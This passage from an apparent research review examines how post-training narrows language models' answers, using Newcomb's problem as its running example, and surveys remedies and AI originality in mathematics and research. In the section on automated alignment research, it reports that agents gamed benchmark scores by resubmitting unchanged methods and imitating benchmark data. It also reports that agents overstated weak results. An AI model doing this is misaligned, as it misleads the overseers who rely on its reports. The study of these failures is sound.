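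In a second test with 900 runs, some of which started with groups of unequal size, 832 reached a point where the expected number of answers from one group was below one per sample. In only 2.6% of those 832 runs did the number rise back above one within the next 200 updates. With samples of eight, a group falls below that threshold when it makes up less than an eighth of the total. If chance once pushed one-box essays below an eighth, a judge that scored one-box and two-box essays identically could still train a policy that almost never recommended one box. Like the small grid that Sinha and colleagues used, the simulation doesn't measure how strong this effect is in a language model.

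### Where reference answers entered Olmo 3's training

The last stage of Olmo 3's training, which Karouzos and colleagues describe as training on verifiable rewards, also used a language model as a judge. According to the developers' technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), reinforcement learning for the Think line used about 105,000 prompts. Programs checked the answers to about four fifths of them, which covered mathematics, code and precise instructions. The rest were general chat prompts, for which Qwen3 32B scored each answer from 0 to 1, comparing it with a reference answer if the prompt had one and judging it without one otherwise.

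The chat prompts came in equal numbers from three sources: college exam questions with answers by experts, existing training examples from which the developers had GPT-4.1 extract reference answers, and real users' conversations. The judge apparently scored the conversations without a reference. If so, the reward depended on a judge with a reference answer for about 14% of the Think prompts and about 18% of the Instruct prompts.

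The last stage's effect on Olmo 3's diversity therefore comes mostly from programmed checks, and the checkpoints can't isolate the small part that comes from reference answers. Instruct, which had a somewhat larger share of prompts graded against reference answers, lost diversity while Think gained some, but the two model lines also entered the stage in different conditions. Mixing subjects may also have weakened the pressure toward reference answers. The developers found that training on all the subjects together produced lower rewards in each subject than training on that subject alone, which they take as a sign of less over-optimisation. A model trained only against reference answers would probably follow them more closely.

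A better test would be to train two copies of the fine-tuned checkpoint, one only on the prompts with reference answers and the other only on those without, and compare their answers on PRISM. The data and checkpoints are public, so other researchers could run this test.

### Imitating a teacher as another form of anchoring

Supervised fine-tuning also trains the model to agree with an answer someone else wrote, though it uses no reward or judge. It can be stricter than reinforcement learning against a reference. Under the rubric in the first section, a one-box essay that met every criterion except the conclusion still earned 0.63. Fine-tuning on an example answer that recommends taking both boxes raises the probability of that text and gives a one-box essay no credit.

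The Think line's examples came mainly from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. *Olmo 3* reports that QwQ-32B supplied most of the mathematics and code, while DeepSeek R1 wrote the answers to the chat and safety prompts. On questions like those in PRISM, the model was therefore largely imitating a single teacher. The next stage used preference pairs in which the favored answer also came from one model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected answer came from a much smaller Qwen model.

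In theory, a model trained to imitate a teacher need not give less varied answers than the teacher does. If a teacher recommends two boxes in 90% of its answers and one box in 10%, a student that learns perfectly from many samples will do the same. The student loses variety because the teacher's answers vary less than the base model's did. DeepSeek's developers trained R1 largely by reinforcement learning, so some of the loss that appears at Olmo 3's fine-tuning stage may have come from reinforcement learning in another company's model. A checkpoint study can show when a model lost variety, but not how its teacher did.

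If fine-tuning and preference optimisation have removed most one-box essays, a later KL penalty helps to keep them rare, because it normally holds the model close to the one those stages produced. Olmo 3's developers used no such penalty, and Karouzos and colleagues suggest that its absence let the Think model recover some of its suppressed answers.

### Whether the other view remains available on request

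All the measurements so far concern what a model says when nobody asks for a particular view. A philosopher who wants the case for one-boxing can ask for it, and a narrow default matters less if the model argues that case well. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested whether training a model toward one side of a disagreement also makes it worse at taking the other.

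They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable options that reflect opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six pairs of values, they trained one copy of a model toward each side, which gave twelve runs per model. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, and also applied DPO to the first and reinforcement learning to the second. At every checkpoint, the models faced new questions in three forms:

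- **Default:** Which option should the person choose?
- **Steering:** Which option should the person choose, according to a value that the prompt describes?
- **Recognition:** Which option expresses that value?

Fine-tuning first changed the models' default answers. Within a small fraction of the first pass through the data, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including those on topics left out of training. Steering, the ability to follow the opposite value when instructed, then declined as training continued, and so did recognition. DPO and reinforcement learning also produced these losses, and a weaker KL penalty made the loss of steering worse. The reinforcement learning runs computed the expected reward exactly over the two options, so the bad luck in sampling that Li and colleagues describe did not contribute.

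These results suggest that the training signal matters more than the algorithm, since three different methods had the same effect when every example favored one side. A rubric whose Essential criterion is "take both boxes" also favors one side, but a real training run would mix it with thousands of unrelated prompts, which could dilute the effect.

Dierking and colleagues asked whether the models couldn't identify the answer that fits the opposite value or could identify it but wouldn't give it. When steering failed, recognition usually failed too, so they conclude that inability was the more common problem. But a model that has learned to pick the trained option, whatever the question, would fail both tests without having forgotten anything. Two of their results fit this explanation. Some checkpoints that no longer picked the opposite option could still argue for it in their own words, although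 this ability also declined with further training. And when the researchers trained the final Llama models on recognition questions alone, both recognition and steering rose from near zero to over 90% after a small number of updates, while the default changed little.

Knowledge that returns so quickly was probably never lost. A model that strongly defaults to two-boxing may therefore still be able to write a good one-box essay on request, perhaps after a little retraining. But users can request only positions they can describe, so someone who has never thought of the simulation argument has to rely on the model to mention it.

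## Experiments that try to restore diversity

If changing one part of training restores variety, that part probably helped to remove it. This inference is safest when researchers change something that ordinary training already includes, such as the KL penalty or the fine-tuning data. It is weaker when they add something new, such as a bonus for being different, because a bonus can restore variety regardless of what reduced it. None of the experiments below trained a model on essays that a judge compared with a written reference, so their results apply only to the parts of reference-anchored training that other methods share.

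Some experiments weaken or remove the KL penalty. *SAGE* (2026) reviews these attempts and reports that they can raise the chance that at least one of many sampled answers is correct, but often make training unstable and can make single answers less accurate. These mixed results fit the theory, because a weaker penalty also lets small differences in score almost entirely determine which answers the model gives.

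### Rescaling the rewards

GX-Chen and colleagues blame the objective itself for the collapse. Their remedy, MARA (Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation), changes the rewards so that the optimum gives every good answer the same probability. Each round of training has five steps:

1. Draw a group of answers and score them as usual.
2. Count an answer as good if its reward reaches a threshold, τ.
3. Pick the good answer that is most probable under the reference policy as the anchor, z.
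4. Replace the reward of each good answer y with R(z) + β log[π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)], and leave the other rewards alone.
5. Update the policy with the new rewards.

In the Newcomb example, the textbook, minority and simulation arguments start with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% and score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. With β = 0.1 and τ = 0.7, the textbook argument is the anchor, and the minority argument's reward rises to 0.97 and the simulation argument's to 1.08. These rewards exactly cancel the starting policy's preference, so each argument ends up with a third of the probability. MARA protects a rare argument only if the judge already scores it at or above τ. If τ is 0.75, the simulation argument keeps its reward of 0.7 and ends up with about 1%, less than the 2% it would have without MARA.

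GX-Chen and colleagues first trained a small Qwen2.5 model to write either 1 or 2 in a set format. Both numbers earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. With ordinary training, across several values of β, the model ended up writing only one of the numbers in all but one run. With MARA, the model ended near an even split in many runs and still got the format right.

This task helps identify causes because the reward did not favor either number. At the optimum, equal rewards preserve the starting ratio, so the objective alone can't explain why a number disappeared completely. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the starting model produced more often, so a few presumably settled on 2, which the optimum would never favor. Random variation in sampling, of the kind that Li, Galhotra and Cardie simulated, is a more likely cause.

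The second test used open-ended requests from real users. A reward model scored Qwen3-1.7B's answers during training, and a different reward model measured their quality afterwards. MARA modified RLOO, so RLOO is the closest baseline.

| Training | Quality | Varied wording | Semantic diversity | Functionally distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.0 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 4.0 |
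| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.9 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.1 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.6 |

GX-Chen and colleagues say on their project page that MARA improves diversity with no loss in quality. This holds for diversity of wording, but semantic diversity stayed below its starting level in both versions. The number of distinct answers rose clearly only with the forward penalty, and that gain was only about twice its standard error. MARA's bonus may be part of the reason, because it depends on how improbable the whole text is. A standard argument in unusual words is also improbable, so the model can get the bonus without producing a new idea.

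Similarly, in a drug discovery test, MARA helped the model find more high-scoring molecules but not clearly more families of them. The number of unique high-scoring molecules rose from 6,569 to 6,834 on one task and from 5,433 to 5,635 on another. A measure of how many broadly different structures they included fell from 67 to 59 on the first task and rose from 35 to 36 on the second.

Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the policy's current probability of giving that answer. This offsets the feedback loop in which common answers get more updates, and each answer's probability ends up proportional to its reward, without any KL penalty. In the Newcomb example, the probabilities would be about 38%, 33% and 29%. But an essay that scores 0.3 would be a third as likely as one that scores 0.9, and because there are far more ways to write a mediocre essay than an excellent one, most of the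 policy's essays could be mediocre.

### Uncertainty about the right standard

GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that diversity is the rational response to not knowing which standard applies. A prompt rarely specifies everything a user wants, and a judge can be wrong, so a set of different answers is safer than several copies of one. Their method, ROSA (Randomized Objectives, Set Actions), replaces the single reward with several possible rewards, each with a probability:

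1. Draw a group of answers and score each one under every standard.
2. For each standard, find the best score in the group.
3. Credit each answer with the amount by which that best score would fall without it.
4. Average the answer's credits over all the standards, weighted by their probabilities.
5. Update the policy, using these averages as advantages.

An answer therefore earns credit only if it does something for the group that no other answer does.

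Suppose a developer grades essays on Newcomb's problem against two reference answers instead of one. The first gives the textbook argument for taking two boxes, and the second gives the minority argument for taking one. An essay scores 1 against a reference if it makes that reference's argument and 0 otherwise, and the two scores are averaged. This would not be enough to keep both arguments in the model's essays, because each argument would earn 0.5 and a policy that always wrote the textbook essay would do as well as one that alternated.

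ROSA does protect it. In a group with three textbook essays and one minority essay, removing one textbook essay leaves the best score under the two-box reference at 1, so none of the three earns any credit. Removing the minority essay lowers the best score under the one-box reference from 1 to 0, so with equal weights that essay earns 0.5. The paper's formula for the best policy gives these shares:

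| Method | Textbook | Minority | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Averaged scores with a very small KL penalty | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| ROSA, equal weights | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| ROSA, weights of 70% and 30%, two essays per group | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| ROSA, weights of 70% and 30%, eight essays per group | 53% | 47% | 0% |

Both main positions survive, but the simulation argument disappears whichever method the developer uses. Under ROSA, it earns no credit because it matches neither reference, and any probability it takes makes the listed arguments less likely to appear. If matching the one-box reference required only the same conclusion, the simulation argument and the minority argument would earn equal credit, so the reward would not ensure that both survive.

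Adding a third reference for the simulation argument might preserve it, but the developer would have to know the argument already. Even then, if the groups are small, the model can entirely drop a listed view that the developer considers unlikely. If the developer gives the three references weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, the best policy with two essays per group produces the three views 67%, 33% and 0% of the time. With eight essays per group, the shares are 41%, 35% and 24%.

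The experiments show that ROSA can preserve opposite answers when separate rewards favor each one. In one experiment, a small model wrote numbers under two contradictory standards. One rewarded numbers with the same parity (odd or even) as the last number in the prompt, and the other rewarded the opposite parity. Ordinary training averaged the two rewards, which cancelled out, so the model learned nothing. With ROSA, the model learned to give both kinds of answer, and a single answer met a given standard about half the time.

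In another experiment, Gemma 2 2B solved mathematics problems under four standards, each requiring a correct answer in a different length range. Ordinary training produced mostly answers of 400 to 1,600 characters, while ROSA produced answers in all four ranges with no loss of accuracy. However, some of the added answers only padded the same argument. In the paper's example, the model simplifies (1+2i)6 − 3i in 196 characters in one answer and uses 4,245 in another, where it solves the problem repeatedly and praises the uses of complex numbers.

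The experiment most relevant to fallible judges used eight judges for each mathematics problem, of which six, three or only one had the right answer. ROSA performed better despite these errors than ordinary training or methods that penalise disagreement among judges. It kept answers that only a minority of judges favoured, including correct ones that averaging across judges would have rejected. This depended on at least one judge recognising the correct answer, and an unfamiliar argument in philosophy may have no such judge.

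### Matching a target distribution

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, propose DMPO (Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization), which tells the policy how to divide its probability among the answers it has just sampled:

1. Draw a group of answers and score them.
2. Give each answer a target share proportional to exp(reward/α), where α sets how evenly to spread the shares.
3. Compute the policy's own preference among the same answers from their average log-probability per token, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage.
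4. Add the average squared difference between the two sets of shares to GRPO's usual loss, with weight λ.

The best results came with α near 1, which makes the target very even. If three essays on Newcomb's problem, one for each argument, scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their target shares would be 37%, 33% and 30%. But in a group of two, a perfect answer would get 73% and a worthless one 27%, so GRPO's term is still needed to suppress bad answers.

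Li and colleagues tested DMPO on hard optimisation problems, such as finding a short route through many cities. These problems have many valid solutions, but few are close to the best. They measured the quality ratio, which compares each valid solution with one from a standard solver and counts invalid solutions as zero. DMPO scored 43.9% on text problems, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. On problems with pictures, DMPO scored 43.1% and GRPO scored 38.4%. On mathematics, average accuracy was 44.5% for DMPO and 42.5% for GRPO.

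They interpret these scores as evidence that DMPO keeps exploring, but they did not count how many different solutions each model gave. A model that always gave the same excellent route would still have a high quality ratio. DMPO's policy entropy was lower than GRPO's, which they interpret as confident, "structured" diversity. GRPO's answers also shrank to under 200 tokens while DMPO's stayed around 400, so longer reasoning could explain some of the gain.

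The DMPO paper attributes the original collapse to the direction of the KL divergence, which GX-Chen and colleagues dispute. DMPO's results can't show who is right, because the method both uses a squared difference instead of forward KL and sets a much more even target. On the picture problems, training with the matching term alone scored 38.5%, almost the same as GRPO alone, so the gain required combining the two.

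### Paying for difference directly

Many other methods add a bonus for answers that differ from the rest of the group. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues object that such a bonus can reward difference for its own sake. They consider three possible answers, where A and B are correct and C is wrong. If an answer's reward is multiplied by its average distance from the others in the group, with two different answers counted as 1 apart, a policy that always gives A scores 0. A policy that gives A half the time and C half the time scores 0.25, although half its answers are wrong.

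Other versions make it optimal to give some wrong answers. If training multiplies the whole group's average reward by its average distance, a large group split evenly between A and B scores 0.50. Giving the wrong answer C a tenth of the probability raises the score to about 0.53. Adding distance as a bonus instead of multiplying by it reduces the problem, but the result depends heavily on the size of the bonus.

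*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) answers this objection with a quality gate. Its method, MoDA (Mode-conditioned Diversity Alignment), trains one model to act as six numbered roles:

1. Give the model the same prompt six times, with the instructions "You are role 1" to "You are role 6".
2. Score each answer with a reward model, and set a minimum score from five answers by the original model to the same prompt.
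3. Give answers that reach the minimum a bonus based on their embedding distance from the most similar of the other five answers.
4. Subtract penalties for excessive length, switching language, bad formatting and mentioning the role.
5. Add a separate reward for quality and update the shared model with GRPO.

The bonus uses the distance to the nearest answer because one strange answer could otherwise raise the average distance for five near-copies. The gate prevents nonsense from earning a bonus, but it can be lenient. The minimum score to pass is the original model's lowest score plus a fraction of the gap between its average and highest scores. If the lowest, average and highest scores are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and the fraction is a half, the minimum is 0.6, which is below the original model's average.

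When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the original Qwen3-8B gave 18 different shades and the MoDA model gave 40. The MoDA model scored 0.482 on semantic diversity, compared with 0.274 for the best model trained with DivPO, which favors answers that are both unusual and good. On a second measure, roughly the effective number of distinct answers, the MoDA model scored 4.4 and the DivPO model 2.86. The MoDA model's average accuracy on seven general tests was 7.0 percentage points higher than the DivPO model's and 10.3 points higher than the original model's. These results suggest that the added variety did not reduce general ability, though the separate quality reward may have produced the gain in accuracy.

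The semantic diversity score overstates how much the ideas varied, because the bonus rewarded embedding distance, which is also what the test measured. On Newcomb's problem, a role might increase its distance from its neighbors more by writing a dialogue or discussing free will than by defending the other choice. The gate also relies on the reward model, so an essay that uses the simulation argument gets no bonus if that model penalizes the argument heavily enough.

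Unlike asking for a particular view, numbered roles let a user who has never heard of the simulation argument ask for six different answers. The roles need not describe viewpoints, since MoDA also worked when the labels were only words such as "apple" and "banana" at the start of the answer. This suggests that the original model could already give more varied answers than it usually did, and that training taught it to use the labels to separate them. Without a label, the model returns to its standard behavior, so its default answers may remain as narrow as before.

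### Answers from several standpoints

*Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) introduces MultiRole-R1, a method that trains a model to reason from several viewpoints. In the first stage, the model proposes roles that would disagree about a question, reasons several times from each one and keeps each role's most frequent answer. The researchers join the reasoning of three roles into one text and fine-tune the model on 2,700 such examples. In the second stage, GRPO rewards a weighted sum of accuracy and diversity. The reward accepts different conclusions from different roles on questions where the correct answer depends on the role.

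These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter model on survey questions about opinions, where the right answer varies by role, and on ethical dilemmas, which have one accepted answer:

| Training | Opinions: accuracy | Opinions: diversity | Ethics: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, but prompted to reason from more roles | 36.4% | 86.9% | 64.4% |
| Fine-tuning on several roles | 43.1% | 85.6% | 67.5% |
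| Fine-tuning, then GRPO for accuracy | 47.2% | 87.5% | 69.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO for accuracy and diversity | 49.1% | 89.7% | 66.8% |

Most of the improvement came before the diversity reward was added. Across all six tests, the reward left this model's average accuracy almost unchanged, at 72.6% against 72.8%, while an 8-billion-parameter model gained 1.3 points. The diversity score measures variety of words and structure within one piece of reasoning, so it does not show whether repeated answers reach different conclusions. Accuracy on opinion questions is better evidence of that, because a model can't do well on them by giving every role the same answer.

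Wang and colleagues see another benefit in the diversity reward: it lets GRPO learn from groups in which every answer is correct and the accuracy rewards are therefore equal. But because GRPO magnifies small differences in reward, a slightly more varied vocabulary can cause a full-sized update in such a group. Training may then reward variety for its own sake, even when the diversity reward has a small weight.

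For Newcomb's problem, this method could train a model to argue both as a convinced two-boxer and as a one-boxer. Like a pair of reference answers, it would preserve positions that someone has already identified. Because the model proposes its own roles, it could suggest a philosopher who takes the simulation argument seriously, but the resulting answer would earn reward only if it matched an accepted one.

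### Protecting the choice of subject

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, change the training data instead of the reward. They argue that fine-tuning teaches a model how to answer, which developers want, but also which subjects and approaches to choose, which is often an accident of a narrow dataset. Their method separates the two:

1. During pretraining, put a short annotation before each document, listing features such as its topic, field and main action.
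2. During fine-tuning, show the model a prompt, an annotation and a response, but train it only to predict the response.
3. When answering a new prompt, let the model write an annotation and then a response that fits it.

The model thus learns to write good responses without being trained directly on which annotation to choose. Fine-tuning could still change how it chooses, because both tasks use the same parameters, but the results suggest that its choices mostly stay the same.

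To measure variety, Springer and colleagues asked models for stories, had another model label features such as location and genre, and calculated how evenly the labels were spread. Adding more training examples made the stories less varied with ordinary fine-tuning but more varied with annotations. On this test, the 2.5-billion-parameter annotated model closed about 85% of the gap in diversity between the ordinary fine-tuned model and the base model. Its responses were also more varied than the ordinary model's on three other sets of open-ended prompts.

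Of these remedies, this one gives the clearest evidence about a cause, because it restores variety without rewarding difference. The result agrees with the checkpoint studies, where fine-tuning caused much of the loss. The remedy also restores variety in what stories are about, as well as in their wording. Springer and colleagues report a better balance of diversity and quality than with ordinary fine-tuning, so the added variety does not seem to come from worse writing.

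An annotation for an essay on Newcomb's problem might name the position and the main argument. The model would then choose each argument about as often as it appeared in the pretraining data, regardless of which ones the fine-tuning examples favored. This would preserve the minority argument, which philosophers have discussed for decades. The model could also still use the simulation argument, but about as rarely as it appears in print.

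## Original ideas in philosophy and alignment research: case reports and arguments

The remedies in the previous section can protect a minority view that somebody has already written down, but most cannot reward a new idea. AI systems have still produced new results in some fields. They have solved open problems in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and done well on alignment problems that come with a score. They have done badly in open-ended AI research. In philosophy, people disagree about what to expect from AI systems and how closely training should hold them to standard answers.

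### New to the model, new to the field, and right

An idea is new to a model if the model did not learn it from its training data, and new to a field if nobody has proposed it there. If a model worked out the simulation argument for taking one box in Newcomb's problem without having seen it in training, the argument would be new to the model but not to decision theory. An argument for taking the opaque box because its color is lucky might be new to decision theory, but it would be worthless. Philosophers and alignment researchers want ideas that are both new to their field and right.

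People can easily mistake an old result for a new one. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder reports in *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* that GPT-5 had only found solutions in the existing literature. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website about Erdős's problems, had listed the problems as open because he personally knew of no solution.

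### New results in mathematics

Epoch AI, an organization that tracks AI progress, has since built a test that makes this mistake less likely. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 Erdős problems that Bloom chose for their difficulty and importance. None had a known solution in August 2026, and specialists are less likely to have overlooked a solution to a problem that many of them care about. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

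The check needs no reference answer. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a program compares the model's submission with a trusted version of the problem. It accepts the submission only if the proof establishes exactly that statement, or its negation, from permitted axioms, and Lean's core can replay the whole proof. A disproof earns as much credit as a proof. By contrast, a rubric with the criterion "take both boxes" favors one conclusion before anyone has read the argument.

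Five models each had one attempt at each of the 68 problems, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. Further attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five, three of them proofs and two disproofs. These results are almost certainly correct and new to the field, since the remaining risks are a bug in the checking software, a badly translated problem or an overlooked earlier solution.

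Astra solved two of the five in every attempt, but another in only two of four attempts and the last two in only one of three attempts each. This inconsistency matters less when a program can pick out the attempt that worked. But if a model wrote an original essay on Newcomb's problem once in every hundred tries, a person would have to read about a hundred essays to find it.

OpenAI reported far more results on October 6, 2026, from a model it had not released. The release contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Some of the results solved problems on Epoch's list. By October 29, 17 of its 68 problems had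 solutions, counting any found without AI.

Many of the October results have still not been fully verified. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it supplied Lean versions of many of the proofs. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports Lean versions for about 42% of the main results. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative told Retraction Watch that OpenAI had published about half the results without full verification.

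The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. It also revised 14 others, as Mint reports in *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

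Some of these results went against expert opinion. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubted whether anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or contradicted what experts believed. They suggested that the model had posed the questions itself, and OpenAI did not respond when a magazine asked about this. Later in October, OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which proposes a limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. Experts had long assumed the hypothesis was true. If the disproof holds up, the model reached the opposite of the standard position on an important question.

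### What a proof check leaves open

A Lean proof shows that a formal statement is true, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the statement captures the original problem and that the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The written paper may also give a different argument from the Lean code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found such a mismatch in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

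People may also be unable to understand a correct argument. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favorite problems unintelligible. Other experts were more positive. Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, thought the papers he looked at cited other authors better.

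A new result need not contain a new idea, either. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a post on a blog hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, criticizes OpenAI's 1,147-page manuscript on the mathematical foundations of particle physics as having few of the new ideas that the subject needs, though this is one critic's view after looking through the material. The distinction matters even more in philosophy, where readers mostly want the argument. A certificate showing that one-boxing is correct would settle the question, but without an intelligible reason, philosophers would learn little from it about rational choice.

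Lean checks also make some routes to a solution harder than others. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) counts the unit distance problem, another Erdős question, among the significant contributions that AI systems had made on their own by July 2026. The proof took 18 pages in ordinary language, but its Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it used a deep result that Lean's library lacked. If a developer rewarded only Lean proofs, training would therefore favor arguments built from results already in the library, though it would not favor a particular conclusion.

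### Alignment research with a score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested AI agents on a part of alignment research where progress is easy to measure. They chose ten common failures of language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Public benchmarks exist for each of these. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on one failure at a time:

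1. Four agents surveyed earlier work.
2. Five research agents each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any result.
3. A monitor read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model.
4. The agents trained small models with the approved methods for about 30 minutes each.
5. A separate program scored the trained models, and the agents used the shared scores to choose their next methods.

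This continued for up to 48 hours. For all ten failures, the best-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

The agents also did better than people, but the setup favored the agents. Chen and colleagues gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to propose methods for the same benchmarks. The agents' best method outscored the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers addressed. However, the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and picking the highest score from that many attempts inflates the result through luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

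Chen and colleagues sorted the agents' methods into families from the existing literature and measured how evenly the agents spread their attempts across those families. The spread stayed roughly flat, with a slight decline, while the scores rose, so good scores did not require an increasing variety of ideas. Because the families came from earlier work, this measure tracks variety among known approaches and would be poor at detecting a completely new one. The experiment shows that agents can find methods that work, but it provides little evidence about how original those methods were.

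Some agents also tried to raise their scores without improving their methods, and Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4% of the 1,601 runs for cheating. Some of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, and others built training data that imitated the benchmark. The researchers could detect this because they had rules and could read the code. In philosophy, an agent might be able to raise its score without breaking any rule by writing an essay that suits the judge's philosophical preferences.

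### Open-ended AI research

Other research questions have no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so agents could not look up the findings. For each question, an agent running on Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional computing power to produce its own paper. The original authors, who knew the questions unusually well, then graded it.

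The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the original authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 overall and the other 1 out of 6. They knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches, and two papers are a very small sample. But a repeat of one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and different agent software had nearly all the same problems.

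A lack of initial ideas was probably not the main problem. The papers scored 3 and 2 out of 4 for originality, and neither scored higher for quality, clarity or significance. The agents' early proposals closely resembled the directions the original authors had taken. This suggests that the agents understood the questions, but these may also have been the obvious directions to try.

The agents did much worse at judging and repairing their work. They tested their hypotheses on small datasets they had made up or selected by hand, then presented weak negative results as substantial findings. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that human graders later found, and never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. They dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half their model budget unspent. Sampling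 more varied ideas would not have fixed this, because the agents couldn't tell that their work was inadequate or find a better way to proceed.

### What the contrast can show about rewards

| Task | Feedback during the work | Who or what decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Erdős problems | Lean accepts or rejects the proof | Proof checker | GPT-6 Astra solved 5 of 68 |
| Common alignment failures | A score for each method | A benchmark hidden from the agents | Improvement on all ten |
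| Unpublished AI research questions | Criticism from AI reviewers | Authors of the original papers | Both papers rejected |

Opus 4.8 succeeded at the alignment tasks and failed at the open-ended ones. Since the same model attempted both, a difference in training can't explain the gap. Clear feedback during the work probably explains part of it. But the agents also had many more attempts at each alignment failure, and improving a small model is easier than writing an acceptable conference paper.

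The mathematical results show that reinforcement learning does not always destroy a model's ability to find something new. OpenAI and other developers use it in training frontier models, and at least one of those models has still produced results that are new and correct. But these cases can't show how training against reference answers affects originality, because none of them compares models trained with different rewards.

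Mathematics would be a good field for that comparison. Researchers could train two copies of one model on the same theorems, rewarding one for any proof that Lean accepts and the other for resemblance to a textbook proof. They could then give both copies open problems, using Lean to check the answers and asking mathematicians to judge whether the methods were new. If the second copy solved fewer problems or used fewer kinds of argument, the type of reward would be the likely cause.

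### Philosophical ability and disposition

Philosophical arguments can't be checked the way Lean checks a proof, but AI systems may still have to do philosophy. Carlsmith argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that philosophy is partly a way of extending concepts to cases they weren't made for. One of his examples is manipulation. People agree that brainwashing is manipulative, but they are less sure about emotional rhetoric. A very capable AI system might predict how a person would respond to every possible phrasing of a question. It would need to decide which phrasings were fair, and it couldn't simply ask the person, because the answer might depend on how it asked.

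Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, wants AI systems to do what he calls human-like philosophy, the kind that people would endorse on reflection. He distinguishes the capability to reason this way from the disposition to actually do so. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to acquire the capability by default, since a system better than people at everything would also be better at philosophy. He therefore worries more about disposition, though he notes that it may matter how early the capability arrives.

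A model that can still argue for one-boxing on request, but hardly ever does so unprompted, has lost more of its disposition to make the argument than of its capability to make it. A philosopher who tested the model only by asking for particular arguments would miss the change.

Doing human-like philosophy is also different from agreeing with the standard answer. Carlsmith notes that one can learn what philosophers agree on without learning whether they are right, and ethics has no experiments to settle that. People might endorse one-boxing on reflection even if the textbooks recommend two-boxing. He also thinks some philosophical questions may have no objective answer. If so, AI systems would need to learn specifically human ways of reasoning, which is a reason to anchor them to human examples of some kind.

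He proposes, among other things, collecting high-quality examples of human philosophy and training models on them. He is more interested in examples of people reasoning through a real case than in the theoretical arguments of most academic papers. Such examples might teach a model how to weigh considerations without teaching it a fixed list of conclusions. But if every example about Newcomb's problem concluded that one should take both boxes, the model could still learn that conclusion along with the method.

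He also proposes using the best human evaluators, because people can sometimes recognize good reasoning that they couldn't have produced. This suits original work better than training on examples does, since evaluators can reward an argument nobody has written before. But it is much more expensive, and good evaluators may disagree.

### Why philosophical ability may not come by default

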